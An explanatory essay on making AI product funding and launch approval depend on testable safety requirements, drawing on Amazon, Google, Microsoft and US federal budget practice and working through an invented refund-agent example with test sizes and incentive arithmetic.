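# Tying safety requirements to funding and launch approval inside AI companies

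## How large technology firms fund and launch products

A large technology company decides whether to fund almost every product it builds and, some months later, whether to release it. One way to control the risks of AI products is to tie safety requirements to these decisions. Managers write down the conditions a product must meet, and they withhold funding or launch approval until someone shows that it meets them.

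A safety requirement here is a stated condition on a product's behaviour or safeguards that a tester can mark as met or not met. "The assistant never gives one customer's address to another in 5,000 test conversations" qualifies, but "The assistant treats customers responsibly" does not, because two honest testers could disagree about it. A gate is a point where work may not continue until a named person or body approves the release of resources (a funding gate) or of the product (a launch gate).

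### The yearly planning round

Most large firms settle their spending once a year. In *How to plan as an engineering executive*, the software executive Will Larson describes a routine that most companies adopt by the time they have a couple of hundred employees. The executive team agrees on a financial plan each year, decides each quarter or half-year what teams should deliver, and may check progress monthly. The financial plan consists of a statement of expected revenue and costs, a more detailed budget, and a headcount plan listing the roles the company means to fill.

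Executives and teams bargain a good deal over plans. Orosz (2021), in *Preparing For the Annual or Biannual Planning*, writes that most companies mix orders from the top with proposals from below. He points to the "W framework", a four-step scheme that two managers drew from their work at Airbnb and Eventbrite. Leaders explain their goals, teams respond with plans, leaders merge the plans into one, and teams confirm that the result is acceptable. Amazon has its own variant, with its own documents.

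A new product enters this round through a funding proposal, which is a written request for resources from a product team (the group that builds and runs one product or feature). At GitLab, a software company that publishes much of its internal handbook, product managers write business cases before any budget exists so that a list is ready when money becomes available, according to GitLab's *Product Development Budgeting Process*. Frost (2022), writing about product management at Dropbox, recalls that managers pitched smaller ideas upward, while executives set targets or approved whole new product lines. A manager who wanted funding needed an executive sponsor. The two numbers that usually mattered in planning were how many people the work required and how much growth it would bring. Neither number measures harm to users, though this is one person's memory of one firm.

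Some funding decisions may also happen outside the written procedure. Larson warns that if a chief executive rewards colleagues who privately ask for more staff, private asking becomes the real process and the jointly agreed plan becomes "a polite fiction". A safety condition on the official form does not affect funding granted this way.

Larson would keep some of this subject out of planning. He complains of planning rounds spent mostly on questions such as whether teams have completed their security reviews, which he considers valuable but solvable elsewhere. He is probably right about finished work, because a yearly meeting of executives is a poor place to check it. But some safety requirements cost money, such as three months of extra testing for a product or a group of employees to check its decisions, and the firm decides whether to fund these in the planning round.

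### Money, staff and compute

A team asks for money, staff and, increasingly, compute, which is the computing power a firm uses to train, test and run AI models. A team with enough money and engineers may still be unable to do the work because another project has the chips.

Large technology companies differ in which uses get computing capacity first. On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood told investors that the company first serves the growing use of its own Copilot assistants, then research and development, and gives what remains to Azure, which rents computing power to customers. Azure's revenue had grown 39% in a year, and Hood said growth would have passed 40% if Azure had received all the graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) that came online in the previous two quarters. At Google, frontier research by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind,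 has first claim on capacity, chief executive Sundar Pichai said in October 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens*. He also said that Google plans its infrastructure two to three years ahead, so a firm can't easily fix a shortage mid-year by buying more capacity.

Giving the laboratory first claim on compute does not end competition for it inside the laboratory. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that less than two years later he told one of his teams that the company had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and that he left for OpenAI soon afterwards. The article also describes executives personally settling such disputes. Fortune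 (2026) found teams competing for chips even at Nvidia, which designs them.

Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (2026) is the clearest public account of how an organisation allocates compute. Ai2 has about 150 researchers and thousands of GPUs, and at any moment the researchers want two to three times more GPUs than it has. Users could originally mark their own jobs as high priority, and eventually every scheduled job was marked that way. Some people also ran empty jobs to hold a place on the machines. Ai2 then switched to budgets, in which leaders decide in advance what share of GPU time each line of research deserves, "like investors", and software schedules jobs accordingly. Because Ai2 is a research institute and its system rations training time, its experience applies only loosely to product funding. Still, it suggests that an organisation can require approval for compute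 before work starts, much as it does for money. Where executives instead move chips between projects from month to month, a safety requirement that applies only in the yearly budget round will miss many of their decisions.

### The launch review

Firms publish much more about launch reviews than about funding decisions. Anyone can read some of the instructions that employees follow for launches, but outsiders learn about funding mostly from former managers, executives talking to investors, and journalists. GitLab is a rare exception, though its product managers still file individual proposals as private entries. Larson notes that an engineer at a private company may never see its financial plan.

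In a launch review, specialists in law, privacy and security, as well as safety for AI products, approve a release or send it back. Under *Getting Approval*, Google's instructions for releasing open-source code, the team creates an entry in an internal launch tool and gives the reviewers access to the code. The entry has a field for each approver, which Google's staff call a "bit". The team requests a review from each approver, answers the comments, and waits until everyone has approved. Reviewers look for trade secrets, licence violations, and patent and privacy problems. If the release contains machine-learning code, trained models or datasets, they also check it against the company's AI Principles. The team's manager decides whether the project is okay to release, and can refer the question to a director or vice-president.

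Each of those approvals is a sign-off, meaning the recorded approval of a named person who answers for the decision. A firm that wants to go ahead with a product that falls short can grant a waiver, which is recorded permission to pass a gate with a requirement unmet. Without the record, nobody could later tell whether the firm made the exception deliberately or overlooked the requirement.

Chromium's *Chrome Security Reviews*, the guidance for Google's web browser, tells teams that reviews won't catch every security bug and that they remain accountable for these bugs even after a specialist signs off.

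Large products go through several reviews at once. In September 2023 the Chrome developers put six of them into the public tool that tracks new browser features. Five cover privacy, security, enterprise, debuggability, and testing, and the sixth is by the owners of the programming interfaces. Stenback (2023), in *Launching streamlined intent process*, announced the change and told developers to request approvals early if in doubt. For ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, Chromium's *The ChromeOS security review process* says the security team can't review a feature until the feature's owner asks. If the reviewer needs more information or an extra safeguard, the feature goes into a state called NeedInfo, and the team can't approve it until the owner supplies what is missing. The launch meetings only track status, because there are too many features to discuss each one at length.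 Reviewers discuss security beforehand, in the design document or in a separate meeting.

AI products go through similar processes. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models, while the many applications that use those models go through launch software, central expert reviews and other forums. Microsoft also has a central pre-release oversight process. These accounts come from the companies themselves and don't show how often reviewers refuse approval.

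### Where staged approval came from

The idea of pausing a project at fixed points to decide whether it should continue is older than the AI industry. Its best-known form is the stage-gate model of Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor. In an interview with Five is (2013), he said that he began by watching project teams in major firms develop new products. The name "stage-gate" first appeared in print in 1988, and Cooper set out the method for managers in *Stage-gate systems* (1990).

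*The Stage-Gate Model* describes Cooper's current version of the process, in which a major project passes through five stages after the initial search for ideas: a quick look at the concept, a business case, development, testing, and launch. Before each stage, senior managers review the project at a gate. The project team brings results that the firm specified in advance, and the managers judge whether the project is ready and what it is worth to the business. They then choose Go, Kill, Hold (pause the project) or Recycle (send it back for more work). These managers control the resources for the next stage, and a Go has to come with a budget, people and a date for the next gate. Cooper wants this requirement to prevent "approval without resources", where everyone agrees to a project but nobody staffs it.

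The approach spread widely. Cooper cites one study in which 88% of American firms that develop new products used it, and a later worldwide survey in which about 54% used it or a similar method. He holds the trademark in Canada and Europe, so he is not a neutral source, but gates are common in business even by the lower figure.

Cooper uses "risk" mainly to mean the risk of wasting the company's money. He compares the process to five-card stud poker, in which the bets rise as the players see more cards. Neither of his two kinds of gate criteria includes harm to people outside the company, so a firm that cares about such harm has to add a criterion for it.

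### An invented example

Suppose a firm has 400 AI product teams and makes 1,200 launches a year (all figures here are invented). That is about three launches per team each year, and about five across the firm every working day. If the firm's executives spent half an hour on each team in the yearly round, they would need 200 hours, or five working weeks. Spending half an hour on each launch would take 600 hours.

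One of these teams asks for $10 million to build an AI agent, a program that takes actions as well as producing text. The agent will read customers' complaints, look up their orders, decide whether the firm owes them refunds, and pay those it owes. The team wants $6 million for twenty staff, $3 million for compute and $1 million for outside services, and it plans to launch ten months after it gets the money. The agent could pay fraudsters who have learned which false stories it accepts, or turn away customers with valid claims.

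### Why the two gates differ in force

The refund team can easily change its design when it submits its proposal. If a reviewer wants the agent only to recommend refunds, with an employee approving each payment, the team rewrites a page and adds the employees to its estimate. Ten months later, the same change means rebuilding finished software, hiring people nobody budgeted for, and explaining to the sales department why the agent it has promised to customers will be late.

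Reviewers know less about a product at the funding gate than they do just before launch. No agent exists to test at that point, so nobody can say how often it would pay the wrong person. Reviewers have a description, some experience with similar products, and guesses. Before launch, testers can run the agent on thousands of old complaints and hire people to try to cheat it. This timing suits Cooper's investor, who makes the large bets once the evidence is good, but it is awkward for a safety reviewer, because acting on the evidence has become expensive by then. The $10 million is already spent whatever the reviewer decides, so strictly speaking it shouldn't count, but the promised date does because missing it would do new damage.

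Funding and launch decisions also start from different assumptions. Requests for money and chips usually exceed the supply, so a team has to argue for approval, and an executive can attach conditions to something the team badly wants. At launch, the team already has its product, and the reviewer has to justify a refusal. Under Google's open-source instructions, the approving manager should lean towards release unless there is a good reason against it. That is reasonable for code libraries, which make up much of what passes through that process, but much less reasonable for a program that pays out money.

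A failed launch review doesn't usually end a project. ChromeOS moves many unready features to a later release, and this mild penalty probably makes it easier for reviewers to speak up. Reviewers have the least leverage over the few features that can't be delayed, for instance because a new device needs them to work.

A company can do a great deal of work on a product before it reaches a strict launch review. When Google faced criticism over Project Dragonfly, a search service it was exploring for China, a spokesperson said that any product's final launch depends on a full, final privacy review, which the company called non-negotiable, and that Dragonfly had never reached that stage. The spokesperson added that privacy and security engineers had advised on the project. Google had already put people to work on Dragonfly, with the required review to come only at the end.

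Launch reviewers know they get involved late, and they try to start sooner. Google's *License Review for Shipping Products* recommends that teams start at least two weeks ahead, because a team may discover that a borrowed component obliges it to share its own proprietary code. Two weeks is enough time to add a licence notice to a settings menu, but not to redesign a refund agent. For large or tricky projects, Chrome's security team offers an optional, informal consultation on the design well before the formal review. Teams that ask for one get comments but no assigned reviewer.

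## Writing safety requirements into the funding proposal

A company can use a funding proposal both to set a safety requirement and to pay for meeting it. Amazon is the best-documented case. It has published one of its real proposals almost in full, and former executives have described how its managers write and judge the others.

### A press release for a product that doesn't exist

An Amazon employee with an idea for a product writes a PR/FAQ, which is a mock press release for the finished product followed by frequently asked questions and their answers. In *Working Backwards*, their 2021 book about Amazon, Colin Bryar and Bill Carr credit this method with most of the company's major products since 2004. Bryar was chief of staff to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Carr was vice-president of digital media. The press release is less than a page long, and the FAQ is five pages at most. The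 questions include ones that customers or journalists might ask and ones that executives will ask, such as what the product will cost to build.

The person who had the idea writes the first draft and calls a one-hour meeting of colleagues with a stake in it. They read the draft in silence and then give general comments, with the most senior people tending to speak last. Then they go through it line by line. The writer revises the draft and eventually presents it to executives. Ten drafts and five meetings with senior leaders are not unusual. In Bryar and Carr's time, most PR/FAQs never became products because hundreds of them competed each year for the same staff and capital.

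Teams write the document before they have code, a budget or headcount, according to Bryar's guide to the method, copied in Intent HQ's *Working Backwards*. Its readers then decide whether to investigate the idea further, build it or set it aside. Amazon Chronicles' *Working Backwards* quotes Dave Limp, then head of Amazon's devices group, who said that a project there has its green light as soon as the executives agree on the document. The next step is to find someone to lead it full-time. Amazon may therefore approve a proposal's promises before choosing the person responsible for keeping them.

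In *Amazon Narratives* (Bryar, Carr and Chokshi, 2021), a podcast interview, Carr recalls Bezos's argument for starting with the press release. Engineers normally build a product and then hand it to the marketers, who may find that it will only sell at $99 when each unit costs $150 to make. If the engineers had known the price limit at the start, they would have designed something else. A safety reviewer who first sees a product shortly before launch is in the same position as those marketers, so giving engineers the safety requirements at the start ought to help too.

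### The six-page memo

For most other decisions, Amazon's staff write a memo of up to six pages. Amazon's *To our shareowners*, Bezos's 2018 letter to investors, describes meetings that begin with everyone silently reading the memo in "a kind of 'study hall'". The reading takes about 20 minutes of a one-hour meeting. The memo's writers propose something specific, such as a sum of money or a product launch, and good writers end with a list of the decisions they need. The people at the meeting then approve the plan or argue about it.

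Authors often begin with tenets, the principles a team has agreed to use when making hard decisions. Agreeing on them can take several meetings, but Carr thinks they are worth the time because he saw people at other companies reopen the same arguments whenever somebody new arrived. A firm could settle a safety principle this way once instead of debating it again at each later meeting.

Bezos writes that, by tradition, authors' names never appear on the memos, because each memo comes from the whole team. That may encourage teamwork, but a safety requirement needs one named owner who has to explain a failure. More helpfully, Bezos points out that anyone could write down what makes a good handstand and check whether a person is doing one, while readers recognise a great memo without being able to define it. A safety requirement should be as easy to define and check as a good handstand.

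### The yearly operating plan

Amazon's groups get most of their staff and money through a yearly plan. In the summer, the company's most senior executives, known as the S-Team, set broad targets. The managers of each group then spend four to eight weeks writing a first operating plan, called OP1, with help from finance and human resources. They review the past year, set out the next year's main projects, and justify their requests for new staff, equipment and marketing money. Directors, vice-presidents or the S-Team itself, depending on the group's size and importance, review the plan and may send it back. In January, after the holiday sales, the group adjusts its plan into OP2, which it follows for the year. After that, only the S-Team can approve changes.

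Leaders then add the headcount and large projects that the S-Team has settled on to each team's OP2 document, according to *ZekeAranyLucas's Twitter Archive*, though some teams may skip OP2 without a document or a meeting. NOBL's *How the Amazon Planning Process Drives Success* lists the questions that teams answer in OP1: what they achieved compared with their plan, what they could achieve with the same investment, and what they would need to grow tenfold. NOBL is an outside consultancy, and its dates for the two rounds don't quite match Bryar and Carr's, so its list deserves less weight. Neither version of OP1 includes a question about harm.

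Each year the S-Team picks the several hundred goals it cares about most from all these plans, and it reviews each of them every quarter. A goal can be as exact as answering 99.99% of calls to a software service within 10 milliseconds. Amazon makes the goals so ambitious that it expects to meet only about three-quarters of them in full. A company that included a safety requirement such as "the agent never pays an impostor" among such goals would bring it to executives' attention, but would also be telling its staff that missing it is normal.

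### What Amazon says about safety

Amazon's public account of AI safety covers how the company develops products but not how it funds them. In Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*, Claire O'Brien Rajkumar, who leads the responsible-AI policy and product team, says the work starts with what a product team wants to launch. Her staff compare the possible harms with eight dimensions of responsible AI, including privacy and security, fairness, and controllability, and turn the risks they find into policies on how the model may behave. For example, before anyone builds an image generator, her team might foresee deepfakes, or pictures in which every doctor is a white man. The developers can then collect more varied images from the start.

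Rahul Gupta, who leads responsible AI in Amazon's general-intelligence group, says in the same article that responsibility is "baked into the product design from day one". The article doesn't mention PR/FAQs, operating plans or budgets, so it's unclear whether this work starts before or after a product is funded. Amazon has a separate framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, describes a launch gate for security, in which product teams are responsible for the security of what they build and central security teams verify before launch that it meets the requirements.

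The Lambda proposal is better evidence about funding. AWS Lambda is a service that runs customers' code on Amazon's computers. *AWS Lambda turns 10* (2024), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief Werner Vogels, reproduces the service's original PR/FAQ with light edits. The PR/FAQ includes answers to three customer questions about security, and its first tenet is "Security without complexity". Vogels also recalls that in the early years Amazon kept customers on separate servers for security, even though this was expensive.

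Amazon's proposal for Lambda was much more exact about speed and reliability than about security. Amazon promised 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of failure a year. It expected a typical call to take 20 to 50 milliseconds and explained that it would measure this by timing a simple program from another Amazon server. On security, it wrote that the service "will be resilient to attack", which no tester could mark as met or not met. The answer about speed, with its expected range and test method, already had the right form for a safety requirement.

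The Lambda team may have covered security because a rule required it, or because customers would ask. No public account from Amazon, or from Bryar and Carr, shows that safety questions are compulsory in a PR/FAQ, a six-page memo or an operating plan. The little evidence available suggests they aren't. Bryar and Carr's book describes the questions section as fairly free-form, with no mandatory questions, although a team proposing a new business must include a forecast of profit and loss. Coda's *Write internal FAQs*, part of a template by Bryar, offers fourteen sample questions about topics such as demand, engineering problems, suppliers, price and competitors. The closest to safety is a question about regulatory or legal issues. The word "risk" appears once, in a question about the upfront investment. Amazon may have stricter rules that it hasn't published.

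### Microsoft's rule of 2022

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard is a set of internal rules for building AI systems. The second version, from 2022, required every team to complete an impact assessment, a document setting out whom a system could harm, how, and what the team would do about it. Teams had to write it early, "typically when defining the product vision and requirements", which is about when an Amazon employee would draft a PR/FAQ. They had to get all the required approvals from their reviewers before development started, and to update the assessment at least once a year, whenever they added a new intended use, and before each new release stage. Microsoft has since replaced this version with a re-engineered standard.

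Microsoft's standard is the closest public example of a safety condition on funding, because a team couldn't properly start work without approval. But that approval didn't control funding. The reviewers came from each organisation's compliance process and had no say over money or staffing, and the standard never mentions budgets. A team could already have its funding and engineers in place while it waited for approval.

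Microsoft also required each team to document acceptable error rates for its system, how it would test them, and the test results before release. The teams chose the rates themselves, and they may not have had to choose them early. Microsoft tagged the requirements that belonged in the impact assessment, and it tagged the error-rate requirements differently. A team could apparently get approval to start development before it had set its error rates.

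### Requirements for the refund agent

Suppose the team that wants $10 million for a refund agent writes in its proposal that "the agent will be safe". Nobody can test that claim or work out what meeting it would cost. The team has to name specific failures instead and say how it would detect each one. A stranger might pose as a customer and collect the customer's refund. The agent might reject valid claims, pay out a large sum by mistake, or fail in a way nobody foresaw. The team could propose four requirements, with figures that are again invented.

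| Requirement | Owner | Test | Threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't reveal or refund a customer's order to an impostor | Fraud manager | Hired testers pose as other customers in 3,000 conversations | No failures | $0.3 million |
| The agent accepts valid claims | Customer service director | The agent decides 2,000 old complaints that employees have judged valid | At most 40 refusals | $0.1 million |
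| An employee approves every refund above $200 | Payments manager | Testers attempt 500 larger refunds in a copy of the payment system | None goes out without approval | $0.3 million |
| The manager on duty can stop all payments | Engineering lead | Five unannounced drills | Payments stop within five minutes each time | $0.1 million |

The real proposal would name the person who owns each requirement. The $0.8 million comes out of the $10 million, so the team has $9.2 million for everything else. If the budget leaves out the testers and the employees who will check large refunds, the team will have to find the money later, when it is behind schedule and short of cash. A separate cost line also makes cuts visible, because a manager who wants to save $300,000 on testing has to strike out a line that the executives have read.

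To meet the requirement on large refunds, the engineers have to build a queue where payments wait for an employee. The $0.3 million covers hiring, training and paying these employees until the next budget round. The firm will have to pay them every year after that, so the cost belongs in later operating plans too.

Microsoft's standard similarly required teams to document how long it would take to turn off a feature everywhere. The refund team goes a little further by setting a limit on that time and testing it with drills.

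A firm can also tie the requirements to the money more tightly by releasing it in stages as the team meets them.

### What 3,000 conversations can show

The test uses 3,000 impostors so that, if the agent resists them all, the team can state with 95% confidence that the agent's failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the agent gives in with the same probability *p* in every conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it resists all 3,000 impostors is (1 − *p*)^3000. This chance is just under 5% when *p* is 0.1%, and lower when *p* is higher.

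When a test finds no failures, you can estimate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of conversations. The limit is about 1% after 300 conversations and about 0.01% after 30,000. At $100 per conversation, these tests would cost $30,000 and $3 million. The larger test would take almost a third of the project's budget, so executives need to settle the threshold when they approve the funding.

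Executives also need to know how many customers a failure rate would affect, so they can judge whether it is acceptable. If impostors make 50,000 attempts a year, a failure rate of 0.1% means that strangers get the order details or money of 50 customers.

The result holds only for conversations like those in the test, and only if those conversations are independent. If the testers invent 300 stories and reword each one ten times, they have closer to 300 independent conversations than 3,000, and the limit rises towards 1%. Real fraudsters are a bigger problem because they look for a story that works and then repeat it, so the failure rate after launch could be far higher than in any test the team wrote beforehand. This is partly why employees approve large refunds and the manager can stop payments.

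A test that allows no failures will also reject some good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 conversations has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 without failing. Its team can reasonably fix the fault and try again, but the proposal should limit the number of attempts, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if nobody improves it. Alternatively, the team can run a longer test and allow one failure, since at most one failure in about 4,750 conversations gives the same assurance as none in 3,000.

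### Who sets the questions and the thresholds

A firm can ask every team the same safety questions or let each team write about safety in its own way. Free text suits Amazon's style, and a thoughtful team will probably write something better than a form would produce. But a team that hasn't thought about impostors won't mention them, and a busy executive may not notice the gap, whereas an empty answer to a standard question is easy to see. Standard forms have a weakness too, because people who fill in the same one every year learn to copy last year's answers. A firm with 400 product teams probably needs a few standard questions, as long as they ask for particulars: whom could the product hurt, what counts as a failure, how will the team test for it, who is responsible for the result, and what will it cost? The answers would fit on one page of a six-page document.

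Thresholds are harder to set. Microsoft let its teams choose the error rates, which is reasonable because the right rate depends on the use. A captioning tool is still useful if it gets one word in fifty wrong, but a refund agent that pays one impostor in fifty is not. However, a team competing for funding has a strong incentive to choose a threshold it expects to pass. A central safety office has less reason to be lenient, but it can't know 400 products well enough to set every threshold.

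The firm can decide who sets each threshold according to the kind of harm. Revealing a customer's personal details is equally bad in any product, so the central office can set one threshold for it. The refund team knows better than the central office how many valid claims employees turn away today, and so whether 40 such refusals in 2,000 would be an improvement. The team can propose that number, and a reviewer from outside the team can approve it before the project is funded.

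### Authors who want approval

An author who needs $10 million will write what the approvers want to read. If executives start to look for safety requirements, every proposal will soon contain some, and they will all sound convincing. Amazon has the conditions for this, since hundreds of proposals compete for funds there. Sonal Chokshi, who hosted the podcast, raised a similar worry with her guests, that memos might favour the best writers just as slides favour the best presenters. Bryar answered that the best thinkers write the best memos, and that some of the best he has read came from people whose first language isn't English. This is a fair answer about style, but it doesn't address optimism, because a clear thinker can also see what the executives are hoping for.

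Somebody can check a written claim later. The Lambda proposal promised support for Java, Node.js, Python and Ruby, but Amazon launched the service with Node.js alone. The proposal also planned to charge for every 250 milliseconds of use, which had changed to every 100 milliseconds by launch. All Things Distributed could list these changes ten years later because the proposal was specific. An author who knows that a reviewer will compare the promise with the result has a reason to be careful.

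This only works if the firm keeps the version the executives approved. Bryar and Carr tell writers to expect many revisions, even after the project has formally started. That is good advice for product features but risky for safety thresholds, because a team running late could change 3,000 conversations to 300 in its fourteenth draft, and the launch reviewer would find that the agent meets its requirement. The firm should store the approved requirements separately and treat any later loosening as a waiver, with a name and a reason attached.

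Later checks also don't catch a promise that was too easy to keep. If the refund team promises that the agent will reject no more than one valid claim in five, the team will very likely meet that limit, and hundreds of customers with valid claims will go without their refunds. The time to object is at the funding meeting, so someone who knows what limit is reasonable has to be in the room during the 20 minutes of silent reading.

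## Making money and staff depend on safety requirements

The refund team's proposal includes $0.8 million for safety work, but once executives approve the $10 million, little stops the team from spending the safety money on something else. If the project is running two months late, it needs engineers more urgently than testers who pose as fraudsters, and the manager who moves the money may intend to put it back. To prevent this, a firm can restrict the safety money to safety work, hold back other money and staff until the team meets its requirements, or make managers' pay depend on the results.

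### Locking the safety money

A ring-fenced budget is money that a team may spend only on one stated purpose. For the refund agent, the finance department would keep the $0.8 million in a separate account, and someone outside the team would have to approve any transfer out of it. Money left over should go back to the firm, so that the team can't fund features by saving on testing.

A locked budget doesn't guarantee that the team spends the money well. In 2000 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget and supervises agencies' spending, told agencies that funding for computer systems would depend on security. OMB's *FY 2001 Report to Congress on Federal Government Information Security Reform* compared what agencies spent on security with how well they performed, and found that higher spending didn't mean better security. The Department of Agriculture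 spent 1% of its technology budget on security, and the Department of Labor spent 17%. The comparison is rough, because an agency with poor security may spend more to repair it, and because budget offices seldom want to conclude that agencies need more money. Still, it is a good reason to check test results as well as spending.

OMB also warned that when agencies separate security funding from the programmes it protects, the people running those programmes begin to ignore security. So the locked account should probably be part of the product's budget, and the product's manager should be responsible for it. But some work is cheaper to share. The Department of Health and Human Services had a fund of more than $20 million for security projects that served all its branches. A firm with 400 product teams could pay for one group of trained impostors instead of having each team hire its own.

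### Releasing money and staff in stages

In Cooper's stage-gate process, a "Go" decision gives a project only the resources to reach the next gate. A firm can add a safety requirement to each gate, so that the team must meet it to get the next part of its budget.

Suppose the refund team gets $3 million at the start, $5 million in month four and $2 million shortly before launch. To earn the $5 million, it must show a prototype that resists 300 impostors, along with a payment queue and a stop button that work in a copy of the payment system. Resisting 300 impostors only shows that the failure rate is below about 1%, and the launch requirement is ten times stricter. But if the design fails even this easier test, the firm wants to know in month four. The full test of 3,000 conversations comes before the last $2 million.

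Staff are harder to hold back than money. A firm can freeze an account overnight, but it would be unfair to hire twenty people and then dismiss eight because a test failed. Instead, it can approve twenty posts, let the team fill twelve, and open the other eight when it releases the second round of funding. The first twelve must include the people who do the safety work, or the team will never qualify for the other eight. Computing power is the easiest to withhold, and a firm can hold back large training runs in the same way.

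Teams also have to wait for a decision at each stage. If the $6 million for staff covers twenty people for ten months, each person costs $30,000 a month, and twelve people waiting two weeks cost about $180,000. A firm that releases money in stages should therefore promise its teams a quick decision.

### A funding rule for secure computer systems

The closest precedent for a safety condition on funding is memorandum M-00-07, which OMB's director, Jacob Lew, sent to the heads of federal agencies on 28 February 2000. Lew (2000), in *Incorporating and Funding Security in Information Systems Investments*, set five conditions for any computer system, new or existing, for which an agency wanted money in the president's budget:

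1. The agency had to make security controls part of the overall design of its systems.
2. It had to show that it understood what the controls would cost, include that cost in the system's lifetime budget, and attach a security plan covering matters such as training, monitoring and the reporting of break-ins.
3. It had to show how it would keep risks acceptable, with controls in proportion to the possible harm.
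4. It had to protect personal information.
5. It had to explain every case in which it used stricter standards than those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Lew wanted controls to be cost-effective, so this condition guarded against spending too much.

In general, the budget office would consider new or continued funding only for systems that met these conditions. Lew added that it would consider funding technology investments only once an agency had shown that its existing systems met them too. This gave agencies that wanted new technology a reason to fix their existing systems.

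According to Nextgov's *OMB's double-edged security sword* (2000), the agencies' technology managers welcomed the extra weight the threat gave to security, but feared that the memo was too vague for them to know what the budget office wanted. Their concern was reasonable. Lew asked for plans and demonstrations but set no thresholds, so an analyst could easily check whether a security plan existed but not whether the system was secure.

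A year later the budget office carried out its threat and put on hold the funding requests for several new and existing systems whose agencies hadn't shown that security was part of the design, Nextgov's *OMB* (2001) reported. The office wouldn't say which systems these were, and officials at NASA and the Commerce Department didn't know of any of their own that were affected. David Nelson, NASA's deputy chief information officer, said that agencies would do anything to avoid losing the money for a project already under way, and that these systems couldn't be shut off quickly.

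The office later added a scoring system, described in *OMB Can Make More Effective Use of Its Investment Reviews* (2005) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Analysts marked each project's business case from 1 to 5 in ten categories, including security and privacy. A security mark of 3 or less put the project on a "Management Watch List" even if its overall mark was 4 or 5. For fiscal year 2005 the list held 621 projects, worth about $22 billion, out of about 1,200 major projects. According to Washington Technology's *IT projects could lose funding* (2004), the administration told Congress it would not support spending on the listed projects until agencies had shown they could address the weaknesses.

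The budget office could enforce this by releasing money in stages. After Congress approves the money, an agency can't spend it until the office releases it, usually by quarter or by project, and the office can attach conditions. It released some money only if the agency had a suitable repair plan. According to OMB's *FY 2003 Report to Congress on Federal Government Information Security Management* (2004), agencies with significant security weaknesses also had to fix the systems they were already running before they spent their 2004 development money. If they needed more money for the repairs, they had to take it from new development.

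### What the auditors found

Agencies reported steady progress, as these figures from OMB's *Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA) 2004 Report to Congress* (2005) show.

| Share of federal systems with | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security costs in the lifetime budget | 62% | 77% | 85% |
| Official approval to operate, after a risk assessment and tests | 47% | 62% | 77% |
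| Security controls tested in the past year | 60% | 64% | 76% |
| A tested plan for keeping the service going after a failure | 35% | 48% | 57% |

The first row, which is closest to what Lew had asked for, improved considerably. But during these years Congress also passed two information-security laws that required yearly reviews, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the threat to funding.

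The quality of the work was less impressive. Each agency has an inspector general, an auditor who works independently of its managers. In 2004, seven of the 24 inspectors general rated their agency's process for approving systems as poor, and two couldn't complete the evaluation. OMB complained earlier that year that the same weaknesses kept coming back. The government seemed much better at planning security for new systems, while too many old ones kept running with serious faults. This fits Nelson's remark, since it is far easier to refuse money to a system nobody depends on yet.

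When GAO looked into what happened to the 621 projects on the watch list, it found that there was no actual list. About a dozen analysts each kept their own records, and the budget office had reached the total by asking them. The office couldn't readily tell GAO which projects it had followed up. It replied that agencies were responsible for the fixes and that it had other ways to track them. The number of projects fell to 342 the next year and then, according to Route Fifty's *OMB tries to sell Congress on management watch list* (2005), to 248. GAO couldn't connect the drop to anything the office had done. The projects may have improved, or the agencies may have learned to write better business cases.

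Another audit suggests that agencies often wrote the security plans that the funding rule required without making the preparations those plans were meant to describe. GAO's *Agencies Need to Improve the Accuracy and Reliability of Investment Information* (2006) compared 29 business cases from five departments with their supporting documents and found gaps in every one. Of the 22 systems already in operation, 21 had a security plan, but for about 77% of the 22, the agency couldn't show how it would detect, report and respond to a break-in.

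In fiscal year 2022, inspectors general at 15 of 23 civilian agencies still judged their agencies' security programmes ineffective, ExecutiveGov reports. The funding rule hadn't solved the problem. But attackers had improved a great deal by then, so this doesn't prove that the rule failed.

A firm could avoid the budget office's worst mistake by keeping one list of every release it has held back, with the unmet requirement, the owner and the date of the next check. A spreadsheet would be enough for 400 product teams.

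### The refund team's incentive

Suppose the refund team weighs only money and, for simplicity, that all its safety work counts towards the next release of $5 million. The team can spend $0.8 million on the safety work, or spend it on features and risk losing the release. If a team that skips the work loses the release with probability *p*, its expected loss is *p* × $5 million. The team does the work when this loss exceeds $0.8 million, which happens when *p* is above 16%.

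Waivers weaken this incentive. If half of the teams that are caught get a waiver, being caught costs $2.5 million on average, and the chance of being caught must exceed 32% for a team to be better off doing the safety work. If three-quarters get waivers, the chance must exceed 64%. If more than 84% do, a team is better off skipping the work even when it is certain to be caught. In general, the chance of being caught must exceed *c* / (*R* × (1 − *w*)), where *c* is the cost of the safety work, *R* is the value of the release, and *w* is the share of caught teams that get waivers.

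The firm can also lock the $0.8 million so that the team can't spend it on features. Skipping the work then saves only effort. If that effort is worth $0.1 million of engineers' time, a 2% chance of losing the release makes the work worthwhile. For smaller releases, the chance has to be higher. With only $2 million at stake and nothing locked, it would have to exceed 40%.

The model assumes that a team that does the work will pass. If the team has only an 80% chance of passing, it pays $0.8 million for the work and still has a one-in-five chance of losing the $5 million. That comes to $1.8 million on average, so the first threshold rises from 16% to 36%. The model also leaves out motives other than the team's budget. Most engineers don't like sending customers' money to thieves, and a manager may fear for her career, so many teams would do the work at much lower odds. The model also omits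 harm to customers, which is the reason for the requirements.

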